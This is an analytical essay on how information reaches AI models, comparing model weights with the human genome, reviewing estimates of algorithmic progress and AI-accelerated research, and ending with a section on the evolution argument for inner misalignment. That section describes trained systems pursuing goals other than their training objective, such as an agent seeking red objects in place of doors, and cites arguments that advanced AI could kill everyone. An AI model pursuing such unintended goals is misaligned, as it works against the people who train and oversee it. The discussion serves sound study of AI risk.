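Gradient descent itself contains no information about French or chemistry. It moves information from the data and the rewards into the weights. People wrote most of the data that language models learn from, and they wrote it for other people to read. The information in the rewards also comes from people, who write the problems, the correct answers and the programs that check answers.

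Researchers choose the training text, and this choice affects every bit the model absorbs, but the choice itself can contain very little information. Suppose researchers want to keep the best tenth of a web crawl of 10 billion documents. Someone who judged each document separately would select about 0.47 bits per document, or nearly 600 megabytes in total. In practice, researchers write a filter that makes all 10 billion judgments automatically. If they compare 16 filters and keep the best, they have selected 4 bits.

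The order in which researchers present the data also affects how much information a model absorbs. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, a choice that takes one bit to specify. The first format listed the moves and then the final position, which is easy to compute from the moves. The second gave the final position first, so the model had to infer moves that could have led to it. The second format was harder to predict and its final loss was higher, but the models absorbed more information from it. After further training on new tasks, these models did as well on chess puzzles as those trained on the first format, and were clearly better at judging which side was winning.

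Some of the structure in a trained model was not in its data, however. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human without studying human games. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of weights. In standard information theory, the network contains hardly more information than the program, because running the program reproduces the network. Finzi and colleagues reply that this is true only for someone with unlimited computing power, and that for everyone else the computation produces new knowledge. AlphaZero also got more than one bit from each game, because it trained its network to imitate the moves favored by a search through future positions.

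Language models may do something similar. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that names the murderer near the end. The author may have picked the murderer first and then invented the clues. A model that predicts the murderer's name has to reason from the clues to the murderer. To lower its loss on such books, it needs a method of inference that the author may never have used or written down.

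Calculation can't replace all data, though. A program can discover good chess openings from the rules alone, but it can't calculate that the French word for "dog" is "chien", or when a particular treaty was signed. A model can learn such facts only from a source that contains them. That source can be text generated by another model, but that model, or one before it, learned the facts from something a person wrote.

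## Model weights compared with the human genome

Whatever gradient descent extracts from text ends up in a file of weights. The file for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). The human genome would fit in 775 megabytes, about 2,000 times less. Both figures measure storage space, and in both cases some of that space holds no useful information.

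### How much of the genome matters

The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, so its raw size is

3.1 × 10⁹ bases × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 775 megabytes

Everybody has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but these differ at only about one base in a thousand, so the second copy adds little information.

Most of the human genome probably has no function. Geneticists look for the functional part by comparing the DNA of many species. Where a change does harm, selection removes it, so the same letter persists for tens of millions of years. The Zoonomia project compared about 240 mammals and reported in 2023 that at least 10.7% of human bases show this pattern, which comes to 83 megabytes. Peck and Waxman's figure of at least 7% comes to about 50 megabytes, and Hledík and colleagues' upper limit of 15% comes to 116 megabytes.

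For the functional part of the genome, 50 to 120 megabytes is a better estimate than the 620 megabytes implied by results from ENCODE, an international project to catalog the genome's working parts. ENCODE announced in 2012 that 80% of the genome takes part in some biochemical activity, but activity is a poor test of function because cells copy plenty of DNA into RNA to no apparent purpose.

Even a base that matters may carry less than 2 bits. Genes use three bases, or 6 bits, to specify one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, a choice that needs only log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits. On the other hand, comparing species can miss DNA that became useful only recently.

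### How much a weight can hold

A 16-bit weight can hold 16 bits, but trained models store far less per weight. In a 2024 paper from the series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much they store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random gender, birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer, and turned the details into short biographies. Because the details were random, they knew exactly how much information there was to learn, which was 47.6 bits per person plus a few bits for the name.

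Allen-Zhu and Li then trained small language models on the biographies and measured the loss only on the words that carried facts. The drop in that loss during training gives the minimum number of bits the weights must contain. Models with 1 million to 500 million weights all peaked at about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. For nearly perfect recall, a model needed one weight for every 1.8 bits. The facts about ten million people amount to 516 million bits, so a model needs about 290 million weights to recall them almost perfectly.

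The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per weight. When useless text outweighed useful text seven to one, their capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth, even with 100 exposures to each fact. When every useful passage began with the same marker, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, capacity fell only by half.

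In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings instead of facts, so there was no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They increased the number of strings until the total a model memorized stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights leveled off at 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Across models with 100,000 to 20 million weights, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. It was only slightly higher when each weight had 32 bits instead of 16, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. The true capacity could be somewhat larger, because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

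The 2-bit figure from Allen-Zhu and Li counts facts that a model could use, for example to answer a question about somebody's birthday, and their models also had to learn the sentences around the facts. The 3.6-bit figure from Morris and colleagues counts raw memorization of useless strings. The first figure is therefore closer to a count of the bases that matter in a genome, and the second to a count of all its bases.

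Converting bits into human knowledge is much less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold everything in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but this assumes that those 20.5 billion words contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights, about 140 times as many, to memorize every fact in the public database Wikidata, given 100 passes through the data.

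### The largest open model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, has more weights than any other model that the public can download, as 刘 reported in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the total as 2.8 trillion. By the two measured capacities, it could hold

2.8 × 10¹² weights × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 700 gigabytes of facts

2.8 × 10¹² weights × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 = 1,260 gigabytes of random strings

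or 900 and 1,600 times the raw size of the genome.

Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the experiments. K3.1 Pro has 5,600 times as many weights as the largest model behind the 2-bit figure and 140,000 times as many as the largest behind the 3.6-bit figure. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cautions that such measurements apply to particular amounts of data and don't establish how capacity grows. In its experiments, the width a model needed to memorize a dataset perfectly grew only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. That trend can't continue forever, because each weight is stored in a fixed number of bits, but it suggests that capacity per weight isn't constant.

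How much information each weight holds also depends on the model's design. K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts: its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models held about 1.3 times less information per weight, but they tested at most 32 experts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 896.

Rounding could reduce the capacity further. Kimi K3 stores its weights in a 4-bit format, and when Allen-Zhu and Li rounded finished models to 4 bits, the capacity fell to 0.7 bits per weight. If K3.1 Pro uses the same format and loses as much capacity, it can hold about 245 gigabytes. The loss may be smaller because Moonshot AI introduced the rounding during post-training, which lets gradient descent compensate for it. Still, a 4-bit weight seems unlikely to hold 3.6 bits of information.

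A model may also learn less than its weights can hold. If Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro on 55 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Olmo 3's pretraining used, the formulas that gave 26 to 43 gigabytes for Olmo 3 would give 110 to 230 gigabytes. A few hundred gigabytes is therefore a safer guess for K3.1 Pro than 1,260, and it is still hundreds of times the size of the genome.

### The genomic bottleneck

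The genome is tiny compared with the brain that it helps to build. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador calculated how much space a complete wiring list would take. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits:

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

This is about 600,000 times the size of the genome, which also has to describe the rest of the body. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, could hold a list of the roughly 7,000 connections between its 302 neurons. The list would take less than 20 kilobytes, and the genome has room for 25 megabytes.

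Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, the human genome has to encode rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience. A rule such as "connect to the four nearest cells of this type" is the same length whether it applies to a thousand neurons or a billion. Some rules are very precise. Midler and Vazquez note that wiring in the fruit fly's brain is much the same from one fly to the next, but they add that genes can specify the rough course of the wiring, not the strengths of individual synapses (the junctions between neurons).

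In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They gave each neuron in an artificial network a short label. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, calculated the strength of every connection from the labels of the two neurons it joined. This compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude. Without any training, the networks rebuilt from the compressed version could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. On complex problems but not simple ones, the rebuilt networks were also better at learning new tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that compression favors simple circuits that are easy to adapt.

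Midler and Vazquez object that earlier simulations with a bottleneck passed learned weights to the next generation, which animals can't do. This is a fair criticism of those simulations as models of evolution, but it doesn't affect the finding that a short set of rules can describe a capable network. The weakness of their own simulation is that it has no bottleneck, because offspring inherit a separate number for every connection.

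Their simulation is more useful for showing what selection stores when individuals can learn. One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform. When Midler and Vazquez let selection act on the weights without learning, the networks kept the pole up for the full 1,000 time steps. When each network also learned during its lifetime, selection never produced networks that could balance the pole at birth. After 2,000 generations, newborn networks dropped the pole after about five steps, no better than untrained ones, though they pushed in the same direction as the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

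In the other task, matching plants and animals with their attributes, selection produced the tenfold gain in learning speed described earlier. It also changed the order of learning. Ordinary networks learned to separate plants from animals first and birds from fish only later, while networks with a long history of selection learned both distinctions at once. These were small networks on simple problems, but the results suggest that even a genome with room for finished skills may come to store a readiness to learn instead.

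A genome's small size might also affect what kind of thinking develops. The forum essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that this limit pushes evolution towards compact methods, such as comparing many options and picking the best, because one short method can replace a long list of responses. Gradient descent works with a fixed number of weights and a fixed amount of calculation, so a short description has little advantage and the result may be a large collection of rules of thumb.

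One commenter replied that training favors simple behavior anyway, because more settings of the weights produce simple behavior than complicated behavior. The essay's author answered that a large table of random numbers usually has no description shorter than itself. Another commenter thought the essay overestimated the bottleneck, since search is useful however much storage there is. Shuvaev and colleagues found that compression changed what their networks were good at, which gives the essay some support, but they didn't test whether compressed networks search more.

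### Which to compare with which

The genome is usually compared with a model's weights, but the training recipe is a fairer match, as in Byrnes's mapping. The weights contain the results of learning, whereas the genome and the recipe are both small and exist before the learner does. Both also depend on a great deal that they don't contain, including an egg cell and an environment to develop in for the genome, and chips and trillions of tokens of text for the recipe.

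The weights then correspond to an adult's synapses, since learning adjusts both. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and could tell about 26 sizes apart, which works out to 4.7 bits per synapse. If human synapses are similar, 10¹⁴ of them could store 59 terabytes, or 76,000 times the size of the genome.

Calculating a comparable ratio for AI requires guessing the size of the training code. Nanochat's 8,000 lines take up about 320 kilobytes. If the training code for a leading model is a hundred times as long, it takes up 32 megabytes, and Kimi K3's weights are 49,000 times larger. The two ratios are close only because of that guess, but even a much longer program would be tiny compared with the weights.

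| Stock | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Before learning* | | |
| Human genome | 775 megabytes | Every base, at 2 bits each |
| Functional part of the genome | 50 to 120 megabytes | Bases where a change does harm |
| Training code for a leading model | 32 megabytes | Characters of code (a guess) |
| *After learning* | | |
| Human synapses | 59 terabytes | Distinguishable sizes, judging by rats |
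| Kimi K3's weights | 1.56 terabytes | Size of the file |
| Facts in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Up to 0.7 terabytes | Capacity at 2 bits per weight |

Buckman pairs the genome with the weights, and there is still a good case for this because both get copied. Every conversation with a model starts from the same weights, much as every cell in a body starts with the same DNA, whereas nobody can copy an adult's synapses. Weights can also pass from one version of a model to the next. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the new model began with all the weights of the old one. The line of descent can also branch, because anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can modify a copy and publish the result.

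But if the weights are the genome, a conversation has to stand in for a human lifetime, and the proportions are then reversed. Kimi K3 can take in about a million tokens at once, from a vocabulary of 160,000, so a full prompt of text contains at most

1,048,576 tokens × 17.3 bits ≈ 18 million bits ≈ 2.3 megabytes

At 2 bits each, the weights could hold about 300,000 times as much information. In humans, the part that learning fills is tens of thousands of times larger than the inherited part.

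Developers also usually stop copying weights when they change the architecture, as Moonshot AI did between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, because the old weights no longer fit the new design, but they can still reuse the recipe. Weights are therefore the better counterpart to the genome for studying how versions of a single model spread and diverge, while the recipe is better for measuring how much natural selection or researchers determine before learning begins.

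## How much progress comes from better recipes

A recipe is far smaller than the weights it helps to produce, but its size is a poor guide to its effect. A better recipe lets a company train an equally good model with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Published estimates range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

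### How to estimate it

The usual method starts with a list of models, with each one's training compute, release date and score on some measure of capability. In the simplest version, the analyst then fits

capability = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × year + constant

Here a is how many points a model gains from ten times the compute, and b is how many it gains from being released a year later with the same compute. A model released one year later can therefore reach the same score with 10^(b/a) times less compute. If a is 10 and b is 8, it needs 10^0.8, or 6.3, times less compute.

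The method measures better recipes only indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital. The remainder includes anything that raises scores without raising the recorded training compute, such as a new architecture, cleaner data or test questions that leaked into the training text.

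The effect of better recipes is hard to separate from the effect of model size, because the newest models tend to be the largest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this overlap could shrink one well-known estimate of total progress by about a factor of ten.

### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency. That is about threefold a year, so the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. The data cover only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, so the figure describes past progress.

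Extending the record to newer models requires a measure of capability that lasts. Most tests are useful only for a year or two, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one long scale. They gave each model a capability, and each test a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

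The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers adjusted all the numbers together until the formula best matched 1,324 real scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 a year.

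A single number misses some differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's showed the opposite pattern. But the scale is good enough to reveal a trend. Epoch AI, which led the study, combined that trend with data on training compute and found that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year, or 216-fold over three years at that rate.

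In the same month, the AI safety nonprofit MIRI published a still higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how much less compute later developers need to match what others have already achieved. For each level of capability, the author listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through their compute over time. The median line for 2023 to 2025 fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's confidence in each level fell about 60-fold a year, so the compute needed halved every two months.

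Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that a few inefficient models had produced this result. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 had a reputation for making up for weak recipes with enormous compute, so any competent successor looks very efficient beside them. Shah suggested separately estimating how fast developers catch up with such models and with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

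When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, so Shah withdrew the claim that those models were driving the result. Shah's other complaint still stands. The rates for individual levels of capability ran from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and a method whose results vary that much can't be precise. Even so, the two ended up with similar views. Shah agreed that threefold is too low for catching up, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall at one level over the following year. The author's forecast was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

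The sixfold figure is the better estimate of progress at leading companies. Catching up is easier because a follower can read the leader's papers and train on answers from the leader's model.

### A few large changes

All of these estimates treat progress as a steady yearly rate. Gundlach and colleagues instead tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to individual improvements. They took a small modern Transformer, reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each made training less than twice as efficient. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, made training tiny models 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual gains. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixtures of experts brings the total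 gain to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

The explanation they found is that some improvements become more valuable as models grow. Before 2017 the standard design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token after another. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer reached an easy target with 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM and a harder target with 29 times less. They estimate an advantage of 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017. Extended to those of 2023, the trend gives

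352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (the 2022 correction to scaling laws) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

On a log scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of this gain and the scaling correction for another 16%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. It also depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights. A slightly different slope for LSTMs would change the figure of 352 considerably.

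If this is right, part of what looks like yearly algorithmic progress is growth in compute. Consider a company that adopted the Transformer in 2018, never changed its recipe again and trained larger models each year. Its efficiency would seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM. The gain from the Transformer is real, but it came from a single choice. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixtures of experts, whose advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

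The distortion is smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old recipe would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new recipe looks 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use the new recipe to train a model on the old budget of 10²⁵. If the old recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the new recipe is 2.5 times as efficient at constant compute. Davidson guesses that companies compare each recipe with a recent one, as in this example. That would make their internal estimates much less misleading than estimates based on a comparison with LSTMs.

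In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes draws on the same experiments but is more skeptical of fast exponential progress. Apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of the other work fits programs to particular chips. This can make a hasty first version perhaps 20 times faster, but the gains are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Other advances made long prompts practical or, like reinforcement learning, added abilities, and Byrnes sees no good way to express these as savings in compute.

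Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms brought about a fourfold gain each year, which would compound to 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes also suspects that companies count some gains twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys many more, and the figure drops to 40% because the chips now wait for one another. If engineers restore it to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the company also records the new chips as growth in compute, so an outsider who multiplies the two figures counts the same improvement twice.

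As a check, Byrnes looked at Karpathy's nanochat. Training it to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 costs $73, while GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might divide:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (fitting programs to chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

The individual factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible. Byrnes wrote the essay quickly and had never trained a language model.

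One reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, credits a new optimizer, Muon, with a twofold gain by itself. It also reports a more than tenfold gain on a test of everyday reasoning, without synthetic data or distillation. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the careful comparison by Wen and colleagues, in which no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The second claim rests on a comparison of model families from different developers. These models probably differ in training text as well as architecture, and Byrnes already allows for large gains from text.

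### Better data and stronger teachers

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, directly separated the gains from better training text and better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public body of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. By 2025, better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so an old design benefited from new text about as much as a new one did. Multiplied together, they increased training efficiency 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

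The training text changed a great deal over that period. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Recent collections start from the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to predict which pages will improve a model.

Patel and Han doubt that the proportions hold for large models. A small model has little room and benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can absorb nearly everything and may run short of text if the filter is too strict. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of work on model design, whose main contribution was to make large training runs possible. Older designs become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. A recipe that prevents a crash at 10²⁵ operations may save no compute at 10¹⁹.

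Data selection belongs to the recipe, so researchers deserve credit for a better filter. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also includes data quality in its definition. But a gain from better data also depends on people outside the research team, such as the people who wrote the web pages or the experts companies pay to write new material.

Distillation, in which a company trains one model on another's output, is a larger source of confusion. Suppose a company reached some level of capability last year with 10²⁵ operations. This year it trains a stronger model with 10²⁶, then uses that model's output to train a small one with 10²⁴. The small model matches last year's, so the recorded saving is tenfold, but the comparison ignores the training run it depended on, which was a hundred times larger than its own. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of given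 quality has fallen about threefold a year. It probably contributes to the catch-up estimates too, since many of the low-compute models in them come from developers who could train on a stronger model's output.

Reasoning models often reach higher scores by writing long chains of reasoning before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning improved models as much as using ten times the pretraining compute. Anyone who counts only training compute will record that gain as a pure saving in compute.

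| Estimate | Period | Yearly saving | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2018 to 2026 | Under 1.4-fold | Core learning algorithm, without the Transformer or the 2022 correction |
| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold | Data and model design, small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | Known changes to pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | All pretraining |
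| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models up to 2025 | 6-fold | Everything that raises test scores |
| MIRI | 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | Catching up, including distillation |

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Evidence from Anthropic supports the view that recipes now matter more than the size of training runs. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of recent growth in model capabilities. That fits Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

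According to backslashN's forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold covers post-training as well as pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's claim covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it also used the figures to argue for a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would subject more of its own models to regulation.

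A rough calculation shows that Kaplan's statement is plausible. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so a Claude model that used fewer than 10²⁶ three years later had less than ten times as much compute. At a rate of sixfold a year, recipes would improve by a factor of 216 over those three years. On a logarithmic scale, they would then account for at least 70% of the combined gain. This percentage is only a rough guide, because the calculation compares models from two companies and uses a sixfold rate based on models up to 2025.

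Some of the gain comes after pretraining. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. These methods are new parts of the recipe, but they also use additional compute.

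Pretraining progress has sped up more recently. Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR shows that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs and better recipes both lower the loss, so we can't tell from the curve how much each contributed.

### A doubled pace, and what paid for it

A METR finding comes closer to separating the effects of better recipes from those of more compute. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, which leaves recipes, data and the research behind them as possible explanations.

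The size of the acceleration is less certain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 on the capability index, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which tests are used, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Unreleased models also matter, because with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate never changed. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

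Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much credit when it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, because it ruled out growth in the compute for training runs but not in the compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and a sensible company will buy K times as much compute to test them. By the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, progress then speeds up by

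K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

With K = 2, the extra labor alone would speed research up by a factor of 1.46, and the extra compute accounts for the remaining factor of 1.37. So 55% of the effect comes from AI labor and 45% from experiments. In Barlark's summary, applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI labor 44% of the acceleration and experiment compute 36%, with 20% unexplained.

The split assumes that a company can keep buying compute at the same price. If each further chip costs more, or has to be diverted from serving customers, the company will buy less and AI's share should be larger. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the price of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli doesn't have Anthropic's figures for experiments.

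Spending data suggest that the effect could be large. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. If the company's experiment compute grew as fast, the formula would make research 4^0.45, or about 1.9, times as productive each year with no change in labor, which would account for nearly all of METR's doubling. But Anthropic's spending was already growing quickly in 2024 and 2025, when METR's method shows a steady pace. Either improvements are getting harder to find, so research needs more and more input to keep the same pace, or the formula overstates what experiments contribute.

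Whether better recipes are due to AI labor or experiment compute matters little for measuring the research loop as a whole, since both are inputs to it. It matters more for deciding whether better recipes can substitute for compute, because a recipe that saves five-sixths of a final run's compute may have taken many times that run's compute to find. Final runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, and estimates of algorithmic progress leave out the rest of that spending.

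### How much compute a few bits can save

A change that makes training m times as efficient reduces the compute needed by a fraction 1 − 1/m. A mixture of experts doubles efficiency, so it saves half the compute. The 2022 scaling correction improves efficiency 3.7-fold, which saves 73%, and a year of sixfold progress saves 83%.

How much compute a change saves has little to do with how long the change takes to describe. The scaling correction replaced one exponent with another, and picking the right one from 16 candidates takes 4 bits. Its effect was equivalent to log₂ 3.7 = 1.9 doublings of compute, or nearly half a doubling per bit. A model generation lasts about a year and, by the middle estimate, involves 500 selected bits. Sixfold progress over that time is 2.6 doublings, or one for every 190 bits. The correction therefore had about 90 times the effect per bit of an average choice. At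 the other extreme, the 20 improvements that Karpathy's agent found made training only 11% faster altogether.

The Transformer is harder to place on this scale. Choosing it over an LSTM takes one bit for someone who already has working code for both, and at 2017 budgets that bit was worth a factor of 77. Inventing the Transformer took many more bits, and describing it fully to an expert who had never seen one might take several hundred. Even counted at several hundred bits, it would have several times the leverage of an average choice.

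The most valuable choices are also easy to miss, because an improvement that grows with scale may look minor in an ablation on a small model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some changes might even hurt small models but help large ones.

A short instruction can save so much compute because it applies to every step of training. A run of half a million gradient steps uses the same architecture and the same ratio of weights to training text throughout, so a flaw in either wastes compute at each step. But the instruction doesn't contain what the model learns, and Chinchilla still learned everything in its weights through gradient descent.

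## Does a weak research loop undercut the evolution argument for misalignment?

Better recipes make models more capable, but they don't settle what a capable model will try to do. The best-known argument that it may try to do the wrong thing starts from human evolution:

1. Natural selection favored one thing in our ancestors, inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the copies of one's genes that relatives pass on.
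2. Humans pursue other things, such as food, sex, friendship and fun, sometimes at the expense of fitness, as when they use contraception.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this result.
4. A trained AI may therefore pursue goals other than its training goal.

Researchers select few bits. This can matter only to premise 3, the claim that the two processes are similar enough, and only if researchers are the counterpart of natural selection.

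### Three statements of the argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its usual vocabulary. In the paper, a system is an optimizer if it searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search through options, so it isn't an optimizer. Gradient descent is one, because it searches through settings of the weights. If the resulting network also searches, for example through possible plans, there are two optimizers, and their objectives may differ. A mismatch between them is called inner misalignment. Outer misalignment is a separate problem, in which the training objective fails to capture what the programmers wanted.

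Suppose programmers reward an agent for reaching doors in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which from its behavior in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skillfully find its way to the furniture instead of a door.

That paper uses evolution as an illustration. A plant carries out responses that selection built in, while a human makes plans to pursue an objective other than fitness. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny. They use it to explain the concepts and, to some extent, to prove that such a mismatch can happen.

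Yudkowsky relied on the analogy much more heavily in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He regards human evolution as the only known case of an outer process producing general intelligence, and humans did not end up pursuing that process's objective. He expects the same to happen again because training corrects false beliefs when they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as it leads to the right behavior in training. He therefore expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do.

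The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the case for a general audience. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* places the argument in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", and Soares described the analogy in the same terms on the podcast Clearer Thinking. One of the book's examples is that a taste for sweetness led our ancestors to calories, but people now make sucralose, a sweetener that has none. The book concludes that the link between what an AI is trained for and what it ends up wanting will be complicated and hard to predict.

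The versions of the evolution argument differ in strength. One example is enough to show that a selection process can produce a creature whose goals differ from what the process selected for. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum essay hostile to the argument, accepts that much, and no measurement in bits could overturn it. The dispute is over how likely this outcome is for AI.

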